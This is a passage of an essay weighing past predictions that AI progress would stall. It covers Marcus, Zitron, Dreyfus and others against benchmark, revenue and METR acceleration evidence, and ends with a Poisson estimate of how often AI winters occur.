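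In April 2024 Marcus returned to the subject in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, which plotted the scores of successive OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores had jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but hardly moved over the next thirteen months. He admitted that there is little room for improvement near the top of a test, so he also plotted results on Connections, a New York Times word puzzle that models still did badly on, and found the same pattern. Several companies had caught up with GPT-4, but none was clearly ahead of it.

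Marcus called this tentative evidence and wrote that the wall he had warned of in 2022 "may finally be approaching". His prediction covers large language models and has no deadline. He added that if returns were diminishing and the models kept making stupid errors, they might never be ready for serious use, and AI companies' valuations could collapse. The argument is weak because thirteen months without another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was not unusual. Nearly three years had separated those two models.

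He was responding to a claim that the models' abilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. He correctly pointed out that the study behind it had measured efficiency. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. This weakened the claim, but Thompson and colleagues had said progress would depend on this kind of improvement. Halving every eight months amounts to a 23-fold reduction over three years, whereas they had estimated a tenfold reduction over three years in image recognition.

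Ed Zitron made the strongest prediction in March 2024, when he wrote in *Have We Reached Peak AI?* that AI could do "not that much, and not much more in the future". He thought models would always make things up because they produce a best guess from their training data rather than from knowledge. He also thought they were too expensive and that copyright lawsuits might force companies to retrain them. He gave AI "three quarters to prove itself", or until about the end of 2024. After that he expected usage to fall, revenue to fall with it and data centres to stand empty. Although the article's title is a question, Zitron later listed it in *Godot Isn't Making it* as a warning that generative AI had already peaked.

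The deadline passed without the collapse. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. These figures contradict Zitron's prediction that revenue would fall, but they don't settle his complaint that the companies spend too much.

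### Where the gains came from after 2024

Late in 2024, Futurism's *Road Block* described reports from inside the industry that gains from simply making language models larger were slowing, including at OpenAI, whose next flagship model had disappointed its own researchers. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus took the reports as proof of what he had written in April.

The reports were about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict words from an enormous body of text. Developers continued to scale up pretraining, but they were also finding other ways to improve their models. OpenAI and others, for example, began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach reasoning. In this method, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programs that have to pass a test, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct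 answer. Over many rounds, the model learns to work through a problem in writing, try another approach when it gets stuck and correct its own mistakes.

A model trained like this can also make good use of more computation when answering. It can write thousands of words of reasoning before it replies, or attempt a question many times and choose the most common answer. This costs more per question, but it lets developers improve the answers without pretraining a larger model.

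OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent example. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o, an improved version of GPT-4, solved 12% of the problems. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when it used the most common of 64 answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment that showed how much of this improvement could come from training. Reinforcement learning alone raised a pretrained model's score on the same exam from 16% to 71%. GPT-5 solved about 95% of the problems on the 2025 exam.

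The sceptics of 2024 may therefore have been right that pretraining was giving smaller returns, but they were wrong to extend this to language models in general, which kept improving by other means. Because Marcus wrote about "LLMs", the later gains count against his prediction, though a narrower one about pretraining alone might have been right.

In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a measure of the overall pace of progress based on how long software tasks take a person. The length of task that the best model could complete had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. Critics made six of the predictions on the worked list during that period. A five-year average could still hide a short pause, such as the thirteen months that Marcus was looking at.

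The more recent evidence covers one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, a version of an index that combines results from many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

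Lorica (2026) describes the estimate's limitations in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. But a stall would mean a figure well below 1, and even the lowest estimate is above 1. The comparison period also began when Zitron wrote that AI would not do much more, so METR found progress speeding up from a period when, by his account, it should already have stopped.

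METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by helping Anthropic's researchers, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. This matters for predictions that AI would stall for lack of computation or data. Thompson and colleagues and Villalobos and colleagues both allowed that better methods could make up for such shortages, and AI systems now do some of the work of finding those methods.

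The result is less relevant to Marcus's and Zitron's complaints about reliability. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning. Models could improve quickly on those tasks and more slowly on work that is hard to check. If so, the measured pace would be a less reliable guide to everyday usefulness, though progress would not have stalled.

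### The worked list

The table gives all 17 predictions. Where a claim had a condition, the condition appears with it.

| Year | Prediction | Claim | Scope | Stated time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | Bar-Hillel | Fully automatic, high-quality translation will not come | Translation without human help | "Foreseeable future" |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | Work on digital computers is close to its limits, with little progress to come in chess and none in everyday language | Most of AI, on digital computers | None; the boundary is "near" |
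| 1966 | ALPAC | There is no prospect of useful machine translation | Unedited machine translation | None; no "immediate or predictable" prospect |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert | Extending perceptrons to many layers will prove sterile | One kind of neural network | None |
| 1973 | Lighthill | General-purpose work meant to unite the field has little future | One part of AI, including much of robotics | No firm deadline |
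| 1984 | McDermott | In the worst case, projects fail and funding and interest collapse | Field-wide, mainly funding | Five years |
| 1986 | Dreyfus and Dreyfus | Expert systems will not consistently match experts, except where people have no intuition to rely on | Expert systems | None |
| 1992 | Dreyfus | General intelligence from facts and rules is a dead end; neural networks will probably fail too | Two methods | None |
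| 2011 | Allen and Greaves | The singularity is not near, unless brain science speeds up massively | Field-wide, capability | 2045, Kurzweil's date |
| 2018 | Marcus | Deep learning may be approaching a wall; AI could face a downturn if driverless cars disappoint | Deep learning for the wall, field-wide for the downturn | None |
| 2018 | Piekniewski | An AI winter is coming | Deep learning, and probably all of AI | None; "perhaps sooner rather than later" |
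| 2020 | Thompson and colleagues | Performance will stagnate unless methods become much more efficient | Deep learning, capability | None; "soon" |
| 2022 | Marcus, in Nautilus | Scaling may already be reaching its limits, and progress needs hybrid systems | Deep learning, capability | None |
| 2022 | Villalobos and colleagues | Text for training will run out and progress might slow, if trends continue | Models that depend on more data | 2026 for high-quality text, 2030 to 2040 for the rest |
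| 2023 | Gates | GPT technology has reached a plateau, and GPT-5 will not be much better than GPT-4 | GPT-type models, capability | The release of GPT-5 |
| 2024 | Marcus | Language models have reached diminishing returns, and valuations may fall if errors persist | Large language models | None |
| 2024 | Zitron | Generative AI has peaked, and usage and revenue will fall unless it proves itself | Generative AI, capability and revenue | Three quarters, to about the end of 2024 |

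## The view that stall predictions almost always fail

Since 2012, AI has kept improving through every period in which someone expected it to stop. Some people who dismiss stall predictions argue that they fail because a typical prediction identifies an obstacle to the way developers build AI at the time. The obstacle may be real, but progress stops only if nobody finds a way around it, and many well-funded people have been looking during the present boom.

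Luu gives the example of Zitron, who predicted in 2024 that language models would never make up fewer things and so would perform no better than they did then. Luu found at the time that a model could write halfway decent code if a program ran the model in a loop until the code compiled and passed its tests. The loop catches many mistakes even if the model makes as many as before. Luu sees a similar flaw in the idea that models must stop improving once they have used up the internet's text, because reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check gives developers another source of training data.

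There are also several ways to improve a model. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four that Todd had expected in March 2025 to keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and better software for letting models work as agents. All four have worked so far. If, for illustration, each had an even chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of all four failing together would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6%. But they are not independent, because they all need chips and money. Expecting investors to leave is therefore a better reason to predict a general stall than finding a flaw in a single technique.

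The claim that every dated prediction has failed is harder to support, because so few predictions had dates. Of the nine predictions since 2011 on the worked list, only two set a deadline that has clearly passed. Gates's deadline was the release of GPT-5, and Zitron's was the end of 2024. Both predictions failed, Zitron's more clearly, but neither was about AI as a whole.

The technology writer John Battelle made a dated prediction about the whole field, that "the AI party" would pause in 2024. In *Looking Back at 2024*, Battelle (2024) thought his predictions had done pretty well, and supported this one with headlines about a stock-market bubble and delays to OpenAI's next model. Those headlines are good evidence that he was right about the mood, but AI's abilities did not pause in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 made large gains in mathematics. The claim that stall predictions always fail is therefore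 defensible only for predictions about capability.

### Luu's scoring of Zitron

Zitron has made far more checkable predictions than most sceptics, so his record is useful even though it covers only one person. Luu began scoring it after seeing a list of Zitron's failed predictions from a Reddit forum whose members want AI to advance faster. Luu suspected that the list's compiler might have picked the worst ones.

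For an earlier review of futurists, Luu had read whole books and generally stopped only when an author became repetitive. Zitron repeats himself so often that Luu would have stopped after a few predictions. So Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for either successes or failures, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. ChatGPT had misread some of the posts, generally in ways that would have made Zitron wrong, and Luu rejected those readings.

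Luu also excluded predictions that could never fail, such as an undated one that a company would have to add subscriptions, and the near-certain prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise more money. The Reddit list had counted the OpenAI prediction as a failed prediction of collapse, although it was correct if read literally.

Luu's reason for leaving out near-certainties is easiest to see with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. For each prediction, the score is

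(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Imagine someone who makes ten bold predictions at 99% confidence and gets them all wrong. Each scores 0.98, which is terrible. If the same person adds ninety trivial predictions at 99% and gets them all right, the average falls to about 0.10. That looks respectable, but nobody should trust the next bold prediction any more than before.

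Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong on "roughly everything", and that his reasoning was wrong too. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot reached 750 million users. Google had forecast 500 million by the end of the year, which Zitron called so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over it.

*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces two more of Zitron's predictions. He thought that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was dying and that even $10 billion was an implausible price for it. It sold for $60 billion in 2026. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he answered "No later than Q2 2026". According to Todd's comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July.

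All three of these predictions are financial. Luu included such predictions for completeness but cared more about predictions of what AI can do, and Zitron also did badly on those. In July 2024, for instance, two months before OpenAI released o1, Zitron wrote that he saw no sign that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could do significantly more than it already did.

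Zitron has also denied improvements after they happened. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu did not score these because they are claims about the past. But they help explain how a prediction can survive its own failure, since someone who doesn't accept that models improved has no reason to think the prediction was wrong. (Luu notes that by mid-2026 Zitron had admitted to some limited improvement.)

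Luu expects the scorecard to contain several mistakes, and thinks a team of people rating the predictions independently would do better. A reader has already pointed out that one prediction Luu took to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. Such errors are unlikely to make Zitron's record a good one. The choice of Zitron matters more, because his failures are weak evidence about sceptics in general. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, finds Zitron's writing far more incendiary than many people remember, and complains that the media keep using him as their AI sceptic when more accurate ones are available. Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, counts sixteen of his own seventeen "high confidence" predictions about 2025 as correct.

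Heer also points out that the failures Luu documents run only to November 2025. Most of the later predictions are still open or can't be tested. Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dates in Zitron's later writing. In a more recent interview, Zitron said language models were probably a $30-billion-a-year industry once you remove the "insane financialization". The two largest companies already have more than three times that in revenue, but he could reply that he meant to exclude much of it.

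His economic argument may yet turn out better than his technical one. Tsai quotes a reader of Luu's post who doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow enough to pay for their commitments, because programmers who use their models heavily may switch to cheaper ones. That could ruin investors even if AI capabilities didn't stall. The switch would even depend on progress, since the cheaper models would have to be good enough to replace the expensive ones.

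### Forecasters who expected slower progress

In October 2026, Todd published a comparison of a wider group's forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The forecasts came from AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Some of them come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

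| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
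| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | Apparently September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders overestimated it a little, and Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. He estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a scenario widely regarded as extreme when it appeared. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's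 rate was about $65 billion.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences gave a combined forecast of 2054 for AI solving problems as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

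Todd had given it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected new ideas to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. He also says he didn't know in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will forecast far too low a score. The same mistake could lead a sceptic to think a system has stalled when it is improving quickly from a very low start.

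These forecasters underestimated AI's progress, but they didn't predict a stall. A superforecaster who forecast revenue of $90 billion expected the industry to grow enormously. The comparison still counts indirectly against stall predictions, because where the outcome beat a forecast of some improvement, a forecast of no improvement would have missed by more. That applies only to the things Todd measured, though, and he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

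People who choose different forecasts can get the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent predictions about AI, of which five had been settled by August 2026. The one that came true was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where a Google model scored 35 points out of 42. The other four overestimated how fast AI would progress. One was that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and another was that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a similar miss, a forecast that AI would score 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year, but the best score it found was 37.2%.

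Such failures don't help the people who predicted a stall, because AI still improved quickly in 2025.

Experts also underestimated the speed of AI progress before the period Todd covers. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared surveys from 2016 and 2022 that asked AI researchers when AI would reach the same 32 milestones. The 2016 group expected six milestones too early and six too late. For the 2022 survey, he counted nine milestones that arrived earlier than expected and none later.

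The second result is less one-sided than it looks. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. His stronger evidence is that ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey, although the researchers had predicted they would take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many experts were picking a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. People who keep saying "in about five years" whatever happens will look accurate when progress is slow and foolish when it speeds up.

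By 2026 some forecasters were revising their views within months. In her January predictions for the year, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by December and about a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. By early March her separate forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete was already clearly too low. She reviewed the ten tasks in August with help from two AI models (Cotra 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*).

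AI had managed one of the easier tasks, playing Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old. In May a Claude model finished one of the games after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and in June a newer one finished another in about 50 hours. But Cotra found no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and she was sure that none had organised a wedding for 100 guests. She thinks poor reliability and judgement would be a serious problem in a project of that size. Marcus and Zitron make similar complaints, and such weaknesses are compatible with rapid progress in mathematics and programming.

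Video is another area where the sceptics have some support. The Hacker News commenter simianwords ridicules Zitron for saying in 2024 that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year". Zitron was right that a year would not be enough, though AI video has improved a great deal, and Luu reports that it is already upending cheaper production work. When Cotra looked in August 2026 for a coherent four-minute film with at least two characters, made from a single paragraph of instructions, the best examples she found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She expected AI to be able to make such a film by the end of the year.

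## The view that sceptics were right more often than remembered

Sceptics look better if the count starts before 2012. Both downturns in the usual histories followed public warnings. Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and ALPAC had all published theirs by 1966, several years before the cuts of the 1970s, and McDermott described the second downturn before it began. On that reading, the sceptics' recall (the share of downturns they predicted) is 100%. The early sceptics also understood better than many AI researchers what symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules, could do. Simon thought machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, while Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus correctly predicted that the methods of the time would fail on ordinary language, and explained why.

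People make similar claims about modern sceptics. The podcast Keen On America calls Marcus's warnings "eerily accurate" and suggests he could have described the events of 2025 a year in advance.

The recall figure is shaky. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus wrote about what machines could do, not about funding. ALPAC and Lighthill were advisers whose reports helped bring about the funding cuts. McDermott didn't expect his own scenario to happen. A strict scorer could decide that none of them predicted an AI winter, which would make recall for this group zero. The claim that sceptics understood symbolic AI better than its builders did has stronger support.

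### Dreyfus in hindsight

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known texts, including Dreyfus's 1965 paper and the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, to learn how someone could recognise a good prediction before the outcome is clear.

They counted any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, even if it had no date. For each one, they looked for unstated assumptions and identified what the author was relying on, which could be a causal model, an extrapolated trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or the author's own judgement. They trusted judgement least, because experts tend to do badly without quick feedback, and people who predict the future of AI get hardly any.

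They also tried to avoid hindsight by asking what a reasonable reader would have believed at the time. They judged predictions by their original wording, not by later clarifications. For predictions by outsiders, they suggest imagining that someone else wrote the text, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking that your opinion of it stays the same.

They considered Dreyfus no more than "an intelligent outsider" with no background in AI, but they found his paper astonishingly prescient and thought he was often "right for the right reasons". He had noticed that AI projects tended to go from early success to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade too. They also credited what he wrote about context and ambiguous language. They were too generous in crediting him with predicting that decent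 chess programs were a long way off, since a program beat him two years later.

Armstrong and colleagues do not credit Dreyfus's conclusions about the limits of digital computers. By 2014 these machines could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus did not foresee that researchers would find new methods to get around the problems he identified. He later said that he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues disregard this because his 1965 paper strongly suggests that he expected progress to stop.

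The Dartmouth proposal makes the result more surprising. The four people who wrote it included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. They broke the problem into parts and knew about many of the difficulties, but still thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. A careful reader would have trusted them over Dreyfus and been wrong. Armstrong and colleagues think the computer scientists of 1965 should have been less certain, and should have watched whether the cycle Dreyfus described continued. They don't conclude that people should believe outsiders, who are usually mistaken.

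Armstrong also posted the assessment on the forum LessWrong, as *AI prediction case study 2*, and a commenter there called Dreyfus a stopped clock. The commenter recalled a machine-learning exercise in which 75% of the cases belonged to class A. A program that always answers "A" gets 75% right without looking at the data, so a cleverer program is impressive only if it beats 75%. Someone who always answers "AI won't do that" will likewise be right whenever AI fails. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus's reasons counted for something, but the commenter thought one success was too little evidence, however good the argument.

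The objection is generally fair, but it doesn't quite fit the 1965 paper, which also named areas where progress would continue. It better fits Dreyfus's view in 1992, when he expected neural networks to fail as symbolic AI had.

### Marcus's 2,218 claims

Goldblatt's dataset from Marcus's newsletter is much larger, covering 474 posts published since May 2022. Claude judged each of the 2,218 claims using the information it had at the time. As a more cautious check, ChatGPT grouped the material into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' documentation.

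Marcus came out ahead overall, and his strongest claims included those about security holes in AI products. Frontpage reproduces a discussion on the forum Hacker News in which Goldblatt gave figures for two categories. Of 120 claims about hallucination (AI systems making things up), 57%, or about 68, were supported. Of 63 claims about an AI bubble, 41%, or about 26, were contradicted. The other 59% were not necessarily all supported, because some claims were still open.

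Goldblatt said the evidence most clearly contradicted Marcus's claims that deep learning is "hitting a wall", and that Marcus made more of these claims even as the contradictions accumulated. Of the claims in the dataset, these come closest to predicting a capability stall.

Several people in the discussion thought the scores were worthless. One complained that no human had checked them and that Goldblatt was asking readers to do work he should have done himself. Another looked up a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and might cause deaths, and found that Claude had marked it "supported" without recording a reason or a source. Goldblatt replied that there was evidence for the claim, including investigations by the American road-safety regulator, but conceded that the dataset didn't contain it. He called the result "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict", though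 he thought the pattern across a whole category was still informative. He had no good answer to the complaint that language models were judging claims about language models.

That defence works only if the errors are roughly random. If Claude tends to agree with any confident criticism of AI, it will make the same mistake across a whole category, and a larger sample won't correct it.

Another commenter pointed out that some of the claims marked "supported" are trivial, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Marcus was presumably complaining about an AI-generated picture, and he was right, but nobody would have disagreed. At least one other verdict seems too harsh. A commenter doubted that Marcus had ever said the bubble would burst by early 2026, and without a deadline it is hard to see how the prediction could be marked "contradicted".

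Even a perfectly scored version could hide a poor record on stall predictions. Suppose a critic makes 90 claims about flaws in AI systems, of which 72 are right, and 10 stall predictions, of which 2 are right. The critic's overall score is 74/100, or 74%, but the hit rate for stall predictions is 20%. (Whether to count a repeated claim every time is a further choice, and it matters a lot for someone who publishes as often as Marcus.)

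### How Marcus scores himself

Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen predictions for 2025 as correct, but that count covers only the predictions he made with high confidence. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he predicted with high confidence, among other things, that artificial general intelligence would not arrive, that hallucinations and reasoning errors would continue, that AI companies would make little or no profit, that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, and that copyright lawsuits would go on. Nearly all of these predictions were that things would stay roughly as they were, and none was that AI would stop improving.

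The predictions that came closest to forecasting a stall were further down the list. Marcus thought, with medium confidence, that 2025 could be the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall and, with low confidence, that there might still be no model that most people would accept as a huge advance on GPT-4 in every area. Neither prediction affects the score of sixteen out of seventeen.

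Most of the high-confidence predictions were probably right, and they were worth making because some prominent people disagreed. Sceptics have a good record against forecasts like Elon Musk's. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he predicted that it would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) notes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no answer.

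Even so, people tend to judge their own predictions generously. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to assess the predictions Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009. Of their 531 assessments, 42% rated a prediction true or weakly true. A review that Kurzweil commissioned had found 102 of 108 correct, or 94%, the same as Marcus's score. Marcus chose much safer predictions than Kurzweil, so his score may well survive an independent check, but it did not come from one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another sceptic, has made his predictions easier to check. He attached dates to many of them at the start of 2018 and has promised to review them in public for 32 years.

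Marcus admits some mistakes. Looking back at 2024, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another large funding round, but it raised one at a valuation of over $150 billion. He also said he had overstated how disillusioned people would be with AI that year. Both errors were about money and enthusiasm, which decide whether there is an AI winter.

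Marcus has kept predicting a financial reversal. In his forecasts for 2026, he said people would come to see 2025 as the peak of the bubble. After a sharp fall in the markets, Marcus (2026) wrote on 5 November that the bubble "may finally have popped", but one bad day for share prices doesn't amount to an AI winter.

Marcus thinks his most important success was the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which compared the scaling laws to Moore's law. In November 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that people were debating whether AI had "hit the wall with scaling laws", and that these were observations like Moore's law, not physical laws. In *Satya Nadella and the three stages of scientific truth*, Marcus (2024) sets the two passages side by side and says that his idea was first ridiculed, then opposed, and is now treated as obvious.

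Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI ridiculed the essay by wishing for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in late 2024 that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Marcus also cites Musk's Grok 3, which took 15 times as much computation as Grok 2 and still made basic mistakes.

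Marcus deserves credit for saying early, when the view was unpopular, that the scaling laws might not last. Nadella's speech supports him less than he suggests, because Nadella was describing a debate. He didn't say that AI had hit a wall, and he named extra computation when a model answers as the next thing to scale. Andreessen's remark is closer to what Marcus had predicted, but it came more than two and a half years after his 2022 essay, and GPT-4 had appeared in between. By 2025 Marcus was arguing that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence, which was true but much narrower than the essay's title. Armstrong and colleagues refused to let Dreyfus reinterpret his paper afterwards, and by the same rule Marcus would be judged on what he wrote in 2022.

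### Flaws and stalls

A blog post from February 2025, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, traces a pattern in Marcus's criticism. In January 2020 he published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and took them as a sign that it was time to invest in other approaches. GPT-3 solved most of them. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. In early 2025 he found the free version of ChatGPT making mistakes in a table of American states, but OpenAI's o1, available to paying users, produced the table correctly. Marcus was right about the mistakes each system made, but more advanced systems avoided most of them.

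Marcus had already answered this kind of argument in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He thinks newer models solve his examples partly because the examples are now in their training data, and that the underlying weaknesses in areas such as physical and mathematical reasoning remain. Training on the examples is a reasonable worry with any published test, and lasting weaknesses would explain why he can keep finding new failures.

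But a weakness can remain while systems get much better. If one model makes something up in one answer out of ten, and its successor does so in one out of a thousand, the prediction "models will still hallucinate" is true of both, although the second makes things up a hundredth as often. Someone who makes that prediction every year could be right every year, even during very fast progress.

Marcus has also speculated about a real slowdown. In the same reply to Newton, he said he would bet a lot that returns from language models would diminish "now or very soon", and that the acceleration of 2019 to 2023 might slow for five years, though not forever. He has always said that artificial general intelligence will come eventually. METR's findings about Anthropic are evidence against such a slowdown so far.

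The best-known advance since Marcus wrote that came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Marcus had partly allowed for this kind of progress. In February 2025 he wrote that giving models more time to reason would help for a while in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, but probably not in the open-ended real world. He was fairly accurate about where the gains would come but underestimated how large they would be.

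### The bet with Brundage

Marcus has made one prediction with clear terms and a deadline. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Four of the tasks are at the limit of what even the most capable people can do. Three of these are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. The other tasks include following a new film well enough to explain its plot twist, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if they think AI could do it with roughly a million dollars of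 computation and ten weeks of one person's work. Ten unrelated systems that each do one task don't qualify.

The loser of the bet donates to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. Going by the money alone, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000/22,000). Early forecasts in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

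At the end of 2025, Marcus judged that no system had done more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had done any. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work over several months. If the judges had to consider a similar result for the task about scientific discoveries, their decision might depend on how much guidance they counted as "little or no human involvement".

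Marcus would win even if AI could do seven of the ten tasks. Such a system would be far more capable than anything available when he made the bet, so he could win without AI having stalled.

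## The view that the record is too thin for a base rate

The past may be too small a sample to learn from, though both people who dismiss stall predictions and people who defend the sceptics treat it as large enough. AI has had two downturns in seventy years, or one if Haigh is right about the 1970s. There have been many more predictions, but most concern the same few booms. AI has also changed so much since 1965 that its early history may be a poor guide to 2026.

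### How little two downturns can settle

Two downturns in 70 years is an average of one every 35 years, or about 0.029 a year, but chance could have strongly affected this figure. Statisticians often model rare events as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. Under this model, a field that averages one downturn every 35 years will have two in some 70-year periods and none or four in others, so a count of two is compatible with many different averages.

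McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists the standard 95% limits for each count. For a count of two they are 0.242 and 7.22. If the true average were as low as 0.242 downturns in 70 years, two or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were as high as 7.22, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 70 gives a yearly rate:

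0.242/70 ≈ 0.003 and 7.22/70 ≈ 0.10

The upper rate, about one downturn every ten years, is about thirty times the lower rate of about one every 290 years. Having two downturns already would be very unlucky at the lower rate, while having only two would be lucky at the upper rate.

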